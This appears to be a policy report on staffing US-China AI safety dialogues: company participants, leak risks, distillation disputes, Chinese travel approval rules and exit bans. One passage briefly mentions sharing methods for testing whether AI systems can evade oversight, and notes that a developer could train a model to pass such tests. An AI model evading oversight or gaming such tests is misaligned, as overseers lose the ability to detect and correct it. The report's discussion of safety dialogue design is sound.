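In October 2026 a security team with Californian roots reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The engineers who ran those evaluations could explain to OpenAI's staff what happened, and OpenAI's staff could describe a worse failure of their own.

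None of these people can promise what their company will do. A safety researcher has no power to delay a launch, and a policy lead may find that the chief executive has changed the policy between meetings. Even a chief executive speaks for only one company, and its rivals may go ahead anyway. Singer adds that developers update models after release and users discover new abilities, so an honest statement about a model's limits can soon be wrong. Foreign participants may still treat an employee's opinion as a commitment because the company is famous.

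### Meetings that company staff have attended

The best-known meetings took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times revealed them in January 2024. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere attended, and that governments knew about the talks. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. The Asia Business Daily reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend, according to DailyAI.

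The convenor was the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa. It had no AI product to sell, which may have made it more acceptable to competing companies. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, told the Financial Times that he wanted to underline the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" that countries share as AI spreads, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). One participant expected further meetings to discuss technical proposals for aligning AI systems with each society's laws and culture. These reports all relay the same newspaper story, and they are evidence of who attended but not that any company or government changed what it did.

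Chinese company staff have been more visible at scientific meetings. People from Zhipu and ByteDance signed the red lines at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Singapore's government then brought company staff from both countries into one process, which met in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The contributors to the 2026 document include six people from large American companies (two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft) and four from large Chinese companies (Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei). Nobody on the list worked for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, which are among China's best-known model developers.

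No safety meeting in 2026 between American and Chinese companies alone seems to have become public. The closest case involved an intermediary, the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI. In October, its delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety and also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks, and whether China would slow down if the United States did (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, relaying Politico). The American researchers may have asked a non-profit about Chinese companies because they had few Chinese engineers to ask, since those engineers could have answered directly.

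Who does the inviting also matters. In May 2026, a group of AI experts and writers from the United States and Britain spent nine days visiting Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad). According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, the companies' technicians were eager to exchange technical knowledge. Two months later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China made its first visit of this kind in seven years and could not get meetings with some of the leading technology companies. Its vice-chairman called the refusals "a data point", according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The US government was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models at about the same time, and the companies may have been reacting to that as much as to the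 commission. Still, a convenor with ties to Congress should expect more refusals than a group of engineers.

### Researchers, policy leads and executives

Companies send different kinds of staff, each useful to a dialogue in a different way. A safety researcher knows how the tests work but cannot change company policy. A policy lead knows the policy and some of the reasons for it. An executive can change the policy but may know the tests only from summaries. The scores below are invented, like those in the earlier guest list.

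| Employee | Knowledge | Authority | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Policy lead | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Executive | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Explaining how a test works takes knowledge and candour. Multiplying those two scores gives the researcher 0.54, the policy lead 0.20 and the executive 0.12. Saying whether the company would adopt a new safeguard takes authority and candour, which gives the executive 0.27, the policy lead 0.16 and the researcher 0.06. A convenor who wants both answers needs two people from the same company, or has to decide which answer matters more.

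Employers can change this ranking because they decide who goes and what that person may discuss. Suppose a company lets its researcher talk only about published work, which cuts the researcher's usable knowledge from 0.9 to 0.5. The score for explaining a test falls to 0.30. If the company also refuses half of such invitations, the researcher's expected score drops to 0.15. The company approves nine in ten invitations for the policy lead, whose job includes talking to outsiders, so the policy lead's expected score is 0.18.

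The convenor would then do slightly better to invite the policy lead, although the researcher knows far more. The researcher becomes the better choice again once the company approves at least 60 per cent of the requests. Convenors can make approval more likely by sending the employer the questions early and leaving unreleased models off the agenda. This routine work may improve the discussion more than finding a more distinguished researcher would.

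Employers also keep control over staff who speak in an individual capacity. Contributors to the Singapore document gave their views on that basis, but they still had to answer to their employers afterwards, as serving officials do after a Track 1.5 meeting.

Executives' past public statements affect how other participants see them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in May 2026 that the company would support an American-led global AI body with China as a possible member (Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*). Few researchers could have said that on the company's behalf. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September, in an essay that also called for a slowdown, that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger" to the world. Chinese participants would remember this if Anthropic sent him, and might hold it against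 a junior colleague too.

### Commercial secrets and dangerous know-how

Companies and convenors both want to prevent leaks, for partly different reasons. Leaking a commercial secret, such as a customer list or a launch plan, mainly affects its owner, but leaking capability know-how (technical insight into building more powerful systems) can also harm people outside the company. Guest and colleagues argue that such a leak could speed up the most advanced work, leaving less time to prepare for it, and give the knowledge to more developers, one of whom might be reckless. Fear of leaks also makes institutions less willing to let their people attend.

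The risk of leakage should therefore affect whom a convenor invites. Besides asking who will respect the rule against technical specifics, a convenor could consider what each candidate knows. Someone who designs safety tests can contribute without describing how the company trains its models, while a training engineer may have little else to contribute. Enthusiasm may be a bigger problem than espionage, since the technicians whom the May visitors met were keen to discuss their work.

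The choice of subject can also reduce the danger. *Topics for Track IIs*, from IAPS, the American think tank that published Guest and colleagues' guide, recommends discussing safety methods that do little to make AI systems more powerful, such as ways to detect when a system is behaving abnormally and ways to keep several systems safe when they interact. Singer would exclude the techniques that testers use to make models reveal sensitive data, along with specialised biological knowledge that could increase risks.

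Each remedy has a cost.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Forbid technical specifics | The discussion may not get beyond what companies have published |
| Choose subjects that help little in building stronger models | Some urgent problems fall outside the list |
| Invite people who test models and not people who train them | The dialogue hears less about what is coming next |
| Let employers check papers in advance | Papers arrive late and say less |
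| Use an intermediary such as Concordia | Answers arrive second-hand |
| Hold a separate meeting for companies | Nobody independent is there to question them |

A rule against sharing specifics weakens the case for inviting company staff, because specifics are what they know that others don't. For example, two teams can't find out why their tests gave different results if neither may describe its test. As an exception, IAPS suggests sharing technical details of how to test for abilities that would help an AI system evade oversight. This is sensible because these details mostly help people trying to catch such a system, although a developer could in principle use them to train a model to pass the tests.

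### Distillation and the ban on Chinese customers

Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one, usually to save money. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. The agencies added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing called the accusation groundless. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes a newer Chinese argument that a ban on distillation would itself be an unfair trade practice.

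A Moonshot engineer who meets Anthropic's staff now has reason to avoid any question about training data, because an answer could reach American investigators. Anthropic's lawyers may not want the meeting at all. A convenor could invite only companies outside the dispute, but would then lose the builders of some of China's strongest models. It is probably better to leave distillation to the official talks, where Washington wanted to raise it anyway. The drawback is that company staff are best placed to say whether copied models have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

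Anthropic went further in September 2025, when it announced that it would no longer serve companies under Chinese control, even if they operate in other countries. The ban applies to customers and does not prevent contact between researchers, and two Anthropic researchers contributed to the 2026 Singapore document alongside employees of Alibaba and Huawei. But because staff of Chinese companies cannot openly use Anthropic's models, they have to trust what Anthropic's staff say about tests of those models or rely on independent testers.

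### Commercial interest

DeepSeek's V4 Pro model cost $3.96 per million output tokens (small units of text the model produces) in the autumn of 2026, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Anthropic charged $20 for the same amount from Claude Opus 5.5. Rules that slowed the release of cheap Chinese models would help American companies keep their customers. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that many of the views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. China Daily called Amodei's proposal to slow down a "self-serving bid for profit".

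Chinese companies also have commercial interests at stake. One person the May visitors met told a Chinese newspaper that such exposure might lead companies like Apple or Walmart to adopt Chinese models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". That fear has some basis. In November the Treasury and the White House science office were reportedly discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A Chinese engineer's frank remark about a safety flaw could help justify such a rule, and it could lose the employer business from customers such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model.

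American companies gain when people think Chinese models are dangerous, and Chinese companies gain when people think they are safe. Remarks are therefore more credible when they go against the speaker's commercial interest, for example when a DeepSeek engineer describes a weakness in DeepSeek's safeguards or an OpenAI researcher finds a Chinese model well protected. Convenors can make such remarks more likely by not inviting salespeople or press officers.

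### How many seats for industry

In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complained that most participants in Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, which they thought narrowed the discussion to geopolitics and national security. They thought scientists and industry experts could identify technical problems and work on solving them, and that collaboration between scientists would help to take politics out of the dialogue. Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, so he knows such meetings first-hand.

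The complaint is less true now than it was in 2024. The National Committee's dialogue on the digital economy included industry members in October 2025, and the Singapore meetings included company staff from both countries. Wyckoff (2026) notes in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that corporate leaders now take part in international AI governance. Dialogues on military AI may not have changed as much. The hope of removing politics is also less realistic for companies now, because the distillation dispute has made several of them parties to the rivalry.

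The objection to giving companies more seats is that they would help shape the rules that bind them. A company could steer a dialogue towards safeguards that it already has and its rivals lack, or away from any legal duty to delay a release. No public evidence shows that a company has done this in a Track II dialogue, though it would be hard to detect because the meetings are confidential. Kimmel advises governments to use the expertise of companies and others outside policy circles while keeping the authority to decide. A government can do this easily, but a Track II dialogue has no authority to decide, and whoever drafts its joint statement has most of the influence.

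The Singapore process is a reasonable model. About ten of its more than 100 contributors came from large AI companies, but none of the 14 members of its steering committee did. The member closest to the industry was Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies supplied information about how they manage agents, but people from outside the companies had most of the control over the final text.

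The right share of company staff depends on the subject. When a dialogue compares testing methods, they could reasonably fill half the seats. When it discusses legal duties for companies, a few could attend as witnesses and leave before the drafting starts, much as IDAIS met officials only after the scientists had agreed their statement. Independent evaluators, who test models without working for the developer, can take some of the remaining technical seats, but they usually depend on companies for early access to models, so they are not entirely free of the same pressure.

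Siddiqui and colleagues, in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, suggest another arrangement, in which international industry groups could admit Chinese companies to their existing discussions or set up a separate track with them, particularly on content provenance (ways of showing where a piece of content came from). This subject would be an easy place to start because companies have less to hide on it. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, had already found Chinese and Western companies making similar safety commitments, which they could compare.

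### The proposal that companies police themselves

Before the September talks, Washington suggested asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to only one of Reuters' anonymous sources. This plan would have made companies central to official cooperation. After the talks, Lim and Kok said that the notification system Bessent had proposed lacked private-sector involvement.

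Self-policing would suit an American government that prefers voluntary arrangements, and companies can often spot an attack that uses their own models before any official does. But it would rely on firms that accuse one another of theft, and neither government could easily tell whether they were sharing everything that mattered. It would also need people in rival companies who know and trust one another. Unofficial dialogues could help build those relationships, but they would have to invite security engineers, who seldom attend. Security engineers deal with attacks as they happen, while a policy lead or safety researcher would probably have to find one first.

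Kimmel's small survey suggests where security engineers could begin. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China to rate twelve possible subjects for a government dialogue. Only two were rated more likely than not to lead to a productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. Companies in both countries run such software, so both would gain from the repairs, and nobody would have to explain how they trained a model. The engineers would still need to agree on how to handle a flaw before it is fixed. An American company would want to know whether its Chinese counterpart had to report the flaw to its government, and the Chinese company could ask the same.

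## How Chinese participants are nominated and approved

Chinese citizens who work for a university, a state institute or the government need travel approval from their employer, and sometimes from higher authorities, to go abroad for work. This is separate from a security clearance, which governs access to secrets. According to press reports, some staff of private AI companies have also needed travel approval since 2026. A convenor who chooses one of these candidates therefore has to wait for others to approve the trip.

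### Who draws up the Chinese list

The Chinese convenor of a dialogue may choose the Chinese participants. The China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund, was the Chinese convenor when the Track II dialogue on the digital economy met in Beijing in October 2025. Its chairman, Xu Lin, led the delegation, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The delegation also included officers of the electronics and semiconductor trade associations and the dean of Peking University's chip school. This method is convenient for the Americans because a Chinese institution knows who is free to take part and whom to ask for permission, but it also means that they mostly meet people whom that institution trusts.

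A foreign convenor can instead invite individuals directly. This lets it choose people whose published work departs from the official line, but each invitee has to get approval without a Chinese partner to vouch for the meeting. Employers may be reluctant to help. In March 2016, the South China University of Technology told its staff to be selective about conferences abroad and not to accept every invitation.

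Government bodies sometimes nominate participants. Under travel rules that Nankai University in Tianjin issued in 2024, a central department writes to the university if it wants to take a mixed delegation, made up of staff from several institutions, abroad. The international office asks the relevant school to recommend someone, and a vice-president signs the reply. Nankai's staff may join a mixed delegation only if the organiser is a central Party or government department, or a subordinate body with its own power to approve foreign trips. If other universities apply the same rule, a research institute without that power cannot take a mixed delegation abroad as one official group, and each member has to apply separately.

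A ministry's nominees probably have good access, but the ministry did not choose them for their candour. A convenor can ask its Chinese partner to propose most of the delegation and request two or three other people by name. If the partner drops one of them, the convenor should ask why.

### One professor's invitation

Nankai University's rules set out the whole procedure that follows a convenor's invitation. Suppose a computer science professor there is invited to a three-day AI safety dialogue in the United States.

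The invitation letter must come from an organisation in a related line of work, or from someone of suitable rank, and both the organisation and the person who signs must suit the professor's own position. It must give the purpose, dates and place of the visit and state who will pay. The inviter must send it from the country the professor will visit, on the inviter's own letterhead and not through an agent. Nankai does not accept invitations from foreign organisations based in China.

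These conditions affect who should sign the invitation. A university leader may be unable to accept a letter from a programme manager at a small non-profit, so an eminent co-convenor is useful for administrative reasons as well as prestige. If an American think tank holds its dialogue in Singapore, a Singaporean host should write to the Chinese guests.

The professor's school then briefs her and has her sign some documents. It also posts the details of the trip on its website or a noticeboard for at least five working days. The notice lists the names and positions of everyone in her group, the itinerary, the invitation letter, a description of the inviter and the funding source. The university normally starts the approval process only after this.

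She has to apply at least 45 days before leaving, or about 52 days if she waits for the notice to finish first, and the visa may take longer. Her school, its Party committee and any other relevant departments have to agree before the vice-president for foreign affairs decides. The university may have to ask a higher authority if the conference deals with "important sensitive issues" or is in a sensitive country. The rules do not define these terms, and an official could reasonably apply them to a meeting with Americans about dangerous AI.

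After the university issues an approval document, Tianjin's municipal foreign affairs office arranges a work passport and the visa. A work passport is separate from a private passport, and its holder may use it only for the approved trip. In exceptional cases, a researcher can get permission to travel on her private passport. She must apply in writing before the trip goes for approval, and she needs the consent of her head of school, the personnel office and a university leader.

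The professor must then keep to the approved route. If the convenor adds a day or a second city before the professor leaves, she has to cancel the approval and apply again. Moving the whole trip to other dates is easier, as long as the trip doesn't get longer.

Within seven days of returning, the participant hands back her passport, which the international office keeps until her next trip. Within 30 days she submits a report, which her school posts publicly for another five working days. Someone from the school also interviews her and keeps a record.

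The public notices conflict with the confidentiality that many dialogues promise. Guest and colleagues suggested keeping some or all names private, but a Chinese participant's employer may publish her name and the inviter's letter before the meeting starts. Nankai exempts matters that legally require secrecy, but a convenor's promise under the Chatham House norm probably does not qualify. A convenor should ask each Chinese guest what the employer will publish before telling everyone else that attendance is confidential.

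The details vary by university. Nankai limits a short trip to 90 days, for example, while the University of Science and Technology of China treats trips of up to 180 days as temporary. Participants in AI dialogues are more likely to come from Tsinghua or a Shanghai institute, whose international offices can explain their own rules.

### The 2016 guidance

The central authorities eased this procedure in 2016, when they issued guidance on short official trips by teaching and research staff at universities and research institutes across the country. Before then, the education or science ministry often took a long time to approve a trip, according to the British Council's *China relaxes controls on academic and research staff travelling overseas*. The guidance let universities plan their own academic travel without asking the government first. It also allowed staff with permanent residence abroad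 to stop using work passports for official trips.

The guidance separates academic exchange from other official travel. The China University of Petroleum in Beijing, which issued its own version in 2017, counts teaching, research, academic visits, major international conferences and work for international academic organisations as academic exchange, but not routine visits between universities. Limits on group size and trip length depend on this distinction. At Nankai, an administrative delegation may have no more than five members, or six if the president or Party secretary is in it. It may stay five days in one country, eight in two or ten in three, including the days it leaves and re-enters China. Academic trips have no fixed limits on size or length.

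A convenor cannot assume that a Track II dialogue will count as academic. A meeting at which scientists compare safety tests fits the definition quite well, but one between former diplomats looks more like a general exchange. A three-day meeting in Washington would only just fit within the administrative limits if the delegation flew home on the last evening. Nankai University allows more time for important visits to several cities in the United States. It also refuses trips that do not match the traveller's specialism, which might be a problem for a computer scientist invited to discuss nuclear command systems.

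The guidance did not remove political supervision. East China Normal University opened its 2016 version with the principle that the Party leads all foreign affairs work, and the China University of Petroleum made its Party secretary chiefly responsible. Some universities also gained the power to approve exchanges later than the British Council's summary suggests. The petroleum university's 2019 rules cite a decision that year by the education ministry to let a group of universities approve trips abroad and visits from foreigners.

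### How the rules differ by post

The approval chain depends on the invitee's job. The first three rows of the table are based on Nankai's rules, and the rest on central documents and press reports.

| Invitee | Who approves | Particular difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | School, its Party committee and a vice-president | Sensitive subjects may go higher |
| Dean or head of a unit | University's Party secretary | Heads of the same unit should not travel at the same time |
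| University president | Party secretary and the Ministry of Education | Cannot be away at the same time as the Party secretary |
| Serving official | A higher body with power over foreign trips | Trip needs a place in the annual plan and budget |
| Retired official | The institution that sends them | Universities rarely send retired people |
| Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | The institute, under the academy's own rules | May have access to secrets |
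| Private company employee | Employer and, reportedly, the government for some | No published list of the people affected |

A university president is harder to invite than a professor because the president is also a leading cadre (a senior post-holder in the Party or state system). Nankai's president and Party secretary sign each other's applications before the ministry decides. Members of the leadership who travel as scholars should normally do so in the holidays and use their own research funds, unless they are attending an important international conference. They should not lead delegations to the same country within six months of one another. If one vice-president leads a delegation to a convenor's country in the spring, another may therefore be unable to lead one there until the autumn.

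Serving officials have even less freedom. The Finance Ministry's 2013 rules on travel funding require Party, government and military bodies and public institutions to plan their trips for the year and stay within budget. An invitation that arrives after the plan is complete must be handled as a special case. The approving body checks whether the trip has a clear official purpose and whether the delegation makes sense, and another department looks into each traveller's criminal record, work and character, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *中国因公出国管理体制及因公护照介绍(2014)* (2017).

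Officials cannot easily avoid this by travelling as private citizens. Nankai's 2016 rules limit private trips by staff to tourism, family visits and other personal business. They also require approval and a closer look at the recent political conduct of Party officials. The Shanghai University of Finance and Economics warns its staff, especially those of division rank and above, not to use private passports for official visits. These are university rules, but a ministry would worry about the same loophole. A Chinese official who joins a Track 1.5 meeting "in a personal capacity" has therefore probably travelled on a work passport, for a purpose that a superior approved.

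Retired officials no longer have a ministry to send them. Those who have joined a university may travel through it. However, Nankai sends retirees only if it has rehired them or they still have research or an important visit to carry out, and it limits rehired retirees to academic trips. The petroleum university counts rehired retirees as research staff if they are still listed on an unfinished project. A former ambassador with an honorary title may therefore have more trouble getting a work trip approved than a retired physicist who still runs a laboratory. Some retired officials may be able to travel privately, depending on their former rank and what they knew.

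State-affiliated laboratories often do some classified work, and China's Law on Guarding State Secrets requires people with access to secrets to get approval before leaving the country. The law forbids approval if the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. The restrictions can continue for a set period after someone leaves a post with that access. This is a particular problem for AI dialogues because a laboratory that tests models for dangerous uses may also work for the police or the armed forces, and a convenor cannot tell from a published CV which staff have access to that work.

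### Exit bans under Order 841

An employer's approval does not guarantee that a person can leave China. The National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) already allowed the authorities to stop certain citizens at the border. A new regulation, State Council Order 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), it is meant to standardise border administration and protect both travellers and national security.

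Article 4 of China's exit and entry regulation matters most for AI researchers. It lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export rules on goods or technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for such a ban, according to the bilingual text published by the China newsletter Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). People who commit offences abroad that harm national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return.

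Specialists disagree about when the order allows exit bans. CISTEC, a Japanese body that works on trade controls, thinks it provides a clear legal basis for bans on security grounds even where nobody has broken a specific export law. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, argue that a ban under this provision requires an actual violation and that nobody can lose the right to leave merely because of their job or employer. The text supports them on the need for a violation, but it covers violations of export controls, technology trade "or other regulations", and that last phrase could cover a lot. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that outsiders would learn how China uses its "wide remit" only from actual cases, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

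The order could still surprise a convenor. Departments normally have to tell people in writing why they cannot leave, but they can skip this if national security or a criminal investigation is involved. A participant with a signed approval, a passport and a visa could therefore learn only at the airport that they cannot leave.

Song and Guan stress that Order 841 creates no general duty to get permission before leaving China. They add that someone who travels without their employer's approval, or fails to hand back a passport, has generally broken the employer's internal rules, but border officers can stop that person only if an authority has imposed a formal ban.

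### Press reports about AI companies

The restrictions on private companies are much less well documented. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States, but did not ban such trips. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* lists the reported reasons as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff.

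In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed government approval to travel abroad. According to the story, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials had notified founders, researchers and executives, choosing them more for their importance to the country than for their seniority or employer. Some AI engineers had already been required to report their trips, but not necessarily to get permission. State-owned companies are known to hold their senior executives' passports, but the government had not usually applied such controls to private firms.

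Bloomberg reported in September that the restrictions had spread to some families. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Nobody outside the government seems to know whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list. Officials reportedly plan to add more names.

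These reports rely on unnamed sources, and both 2026 stories come from one news agency. The industry ministry did not respond to either, and no published rule lists the people affected. The reports are still plausible because China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers, and the two stories are consistent with each other. In the spring of 2026, the authorities also reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the company.

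Founders and leading researchers at the best-known laboratories will probably need government permission, but this may not apply to everyone in the industry. Concordia AI's staff were able to visit OpenAI in October 2026, but Concordia is a non-profit that does not build models. No DeepSeek or Moonshot staff were among the contributors to the Singapore document that May. This is consistent with the reports that permission is needed, but also with the simpler explanation that the companies were not interested.

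### American visas

A Chinese participant with every Chinese approval can still fail to get an American visa. Yao Yunzhu partly blamed visas and treatment at airports for the decline of the nuclear dialogue, and the problem has continued. In October 2025 the American and Chinese members of the digital economy dialogue jointly recommended that Washington consider easing conference visas for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors and avoid "unjustified visa denials". They gave no figures, so it is hard to say how often refusals stop people from attending.

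Nankai University will not send anyone on official business to a country that has rejected their private visa application. A professor who was refused an American tourist visa may therefore be unable to attend a dialogue in the United States, even if a consular officer would now approve her application.

Beijing and Washington are most cautious about many of the same people. Beijing worries that an engineer who knows how the strongest Chinese models work will reveal sensitive information or take a job abroad, and Washington worries that the same engineer will learn sensitive information. Both find it easier to approve travel for someone who writes about AI policy in general terms. A dialogue in the United States may therefore lack the technical knowledge it most needs, even when nobody has objected to the meeting itself.

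### Reading a delegation after approval

The Chinese participants in a meeting abroad are those who were willing to apply and whom the authorities allowed to go. Their views may differ from those of the people originally invited, and the convenor sees only who attends.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a convenor invites ten Chinese experts, four of whom privately disagree with an official position. If half of those four and nine in ten of the other six get approval, the delegation will have on average 2 dissenters and 5.4 supporters. Dissenters would then make up 27 per cent of the delegation, compared with 40 per cent of those invited. If only half of the dissenters who attend speak openly in front of their colleagues, the foreign participants will hear disagreement from about one delegate in seven, and could easily conclude that Chinese experts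 are nearly unanimous.

Nobody has published actual refusal rates, and the effect may be small for a professor who goes to conferences every year. The Foreign Ministry's description of the vetting mentions criminal records and character but not opinions. But there is some evidence that politics matters. Nankai's rules of early 2016 required anyone going abroad on official business to support the Party's line and policies. The 2024 rules no longer list that condition, but they include an instruction to defend national interests, and the Party committee still has to sign. Self-selection may matter more than refusal, because someone who expects an awkward conversation with a Party secretary can tell the convenor that she is busy.

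Approval might even favour candid people in some cases. An institute may send a researcher abroad because her superiors trust her judgement, and she may feel freer to speak than a colleague they have never sent. Approval alone is therefore weak evidence of how frank any one person will be.

When a Chinese expert repeats a position that Beijing has already published, the remark is weak evidence of what the expert thinks, since most people who could get to the meeting would have said the same. A remark that goes against the position is stronger evidence, because the speaker took some risk to make it, though someone senior may have approved it to test the reaction. The evidence is stronger if the same person has made a similar point in a Chinese journal, where the audience is domestic.

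Song and Guan advise Chinese technology companies to set "clearly defined information boundaries" for staff who travel and to keep written records. They warn that even a conversation could count as a cross-border transfer of controlled technology. An engineer who does not answer a question about a safety test may be following such instructions rather than hiding an opinion. Asking participants in advance which subjects they cannot discuss would prevent some misunderstandings.

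A convenor can also keep a record of every invitation, including who declined, at what stage and who came instead. After several rounds, the record may show that people from one type of institution never attend. This pattern would be visible even though the reasons people give for not attending will not always be true.

### What convenors can do

Inviting people early is the easiest remedy. Four months is a reasonable allowance, given Nankai's minimum of about 52 days and the time needed for the letter and a visa. But a long lead time gives an employer more time to agree with the participant on what she will say, so she may arrive with prepared remarks. AI also changes quickly, so the agenda may be out of date by the meeting. A convenor can reduce both problems by stating the subject honestly in the letter and sending the detailed questions a few weeks before the meeting.

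Order 841 makes anyone who issues an invitation responsible for the truth of its contents, and a traveller who submits false material may not be allowed to leave the country. A convenor who calls a security dialogue a "computer science workshop" to speed up approval would risk having the guest stopped from travelling.

Substitutes protect against late refusals, but each needs a separate letter and approval, so the convenor has to name them at the start. If the convenor leaves the choice to the invitee's employer, the employer is likely to send someone more cautious. A substitute from another institution is better, because that institution has its own Party committee and its own view of the meeting. This may strain relations somewhat with the invitee's employer, which may feel that it has lost a seat.

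When a dialogue meets in China, the Chinese participants do not need travel approval, although the host may need permission to receive foreigners. People who cannot easily leave the country can also attend. The American and British visitors who toured Chinese companies in May 2026 met staff of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the kind of people a convenor might struggle to bring to California. Senior people find it easier to attend at home, as happened when the nuclear dialogue met in Beijing, but juniors may say less in front of them. The local host also has more control over the participant list.

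Some foreigners cannot or will not go to China. Order 841 provides for refusing entry to people on China's sanctions lists, which could exclude a well-known American critic. Others may fear that China will not let them leave. Chong raised the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in Yunnan in June 2026 on suspicion of breaking Chinese law. The US government says China held the analyst improperly. A dialogue that meets only in China could therefore include frank Chinese engineers but no sceptical Americans.

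Guest and colleagues recommend meeting in neutral places such as Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries. Chinese participants then don't need an American visa, but they still need Chinese approval to attend. Hong Kong is a partial compromise, because Nankai asks its staff for 30 days' notice instead of 45, though they still need permission to go there on official business. A convenor who alternates between China and a third country would meet both people who cannot travel and people who speak more freely away from home.

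Video meetings need no passport or visa and can include someone whose approval failed at the last minute. They discourage candour, since anyone could be recording or listening out of view, and there are no coffee breaks for private conversation. The technology rules still apply, because Song and Guan list remote access among the things companies should check. Video is best for people who have already met and for subjects that are not sensitive, such as the wording of a glossary. When a Chinese engineer cannot come, a short paper cleared by her employer is often more useful than an hour-long video call with her, although it will contain only what the employer was willing to publish.

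## Matching American and Chinese delegations

Convenors try to give each participant a counterpart with a comparable function on the other side, because otherwise the two delegations may have little to say to each other. Job titles are a poor guide because the two countries divide the work on AI differently. The official talks in Geneva in 2024 are often cited as an example of poorly matched delegations.

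### The Geneva meeting

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first dialogue on AI. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account in Pakistan Today, Yang Tao, head of the ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, co-chaired the meeting with two Americans: Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

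Chhabra, Center and Yang were similar in rank, all a few levels below the top of their organisations. But Chhabra and Center were responsible for technology, while Yang handled the whole relationship with the United States. For him AI was one subject among many, and American limits on chip sales were a standing grievance.

The two sides also wanted different things from the day. According to Geopolitechs, China saw the talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel on AI risk and misuse. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI sector and argued that the United Nations should lead global governance. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but it ended without a joint statement or joint project.

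American accounts of the Geneva meeting contradict one another. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* instead describes the Americans as generalists from the diplomatic service and the White House, and says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" at the meeting.

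Chinese accounts blame American policy and do not criticise either side's choice of delegates. The Foreign Ministry stressed its "firm stance" on the restrictions, and some Chinese experts said at the time that Washington had to give up technological protectionism for the dialogue to make progress.

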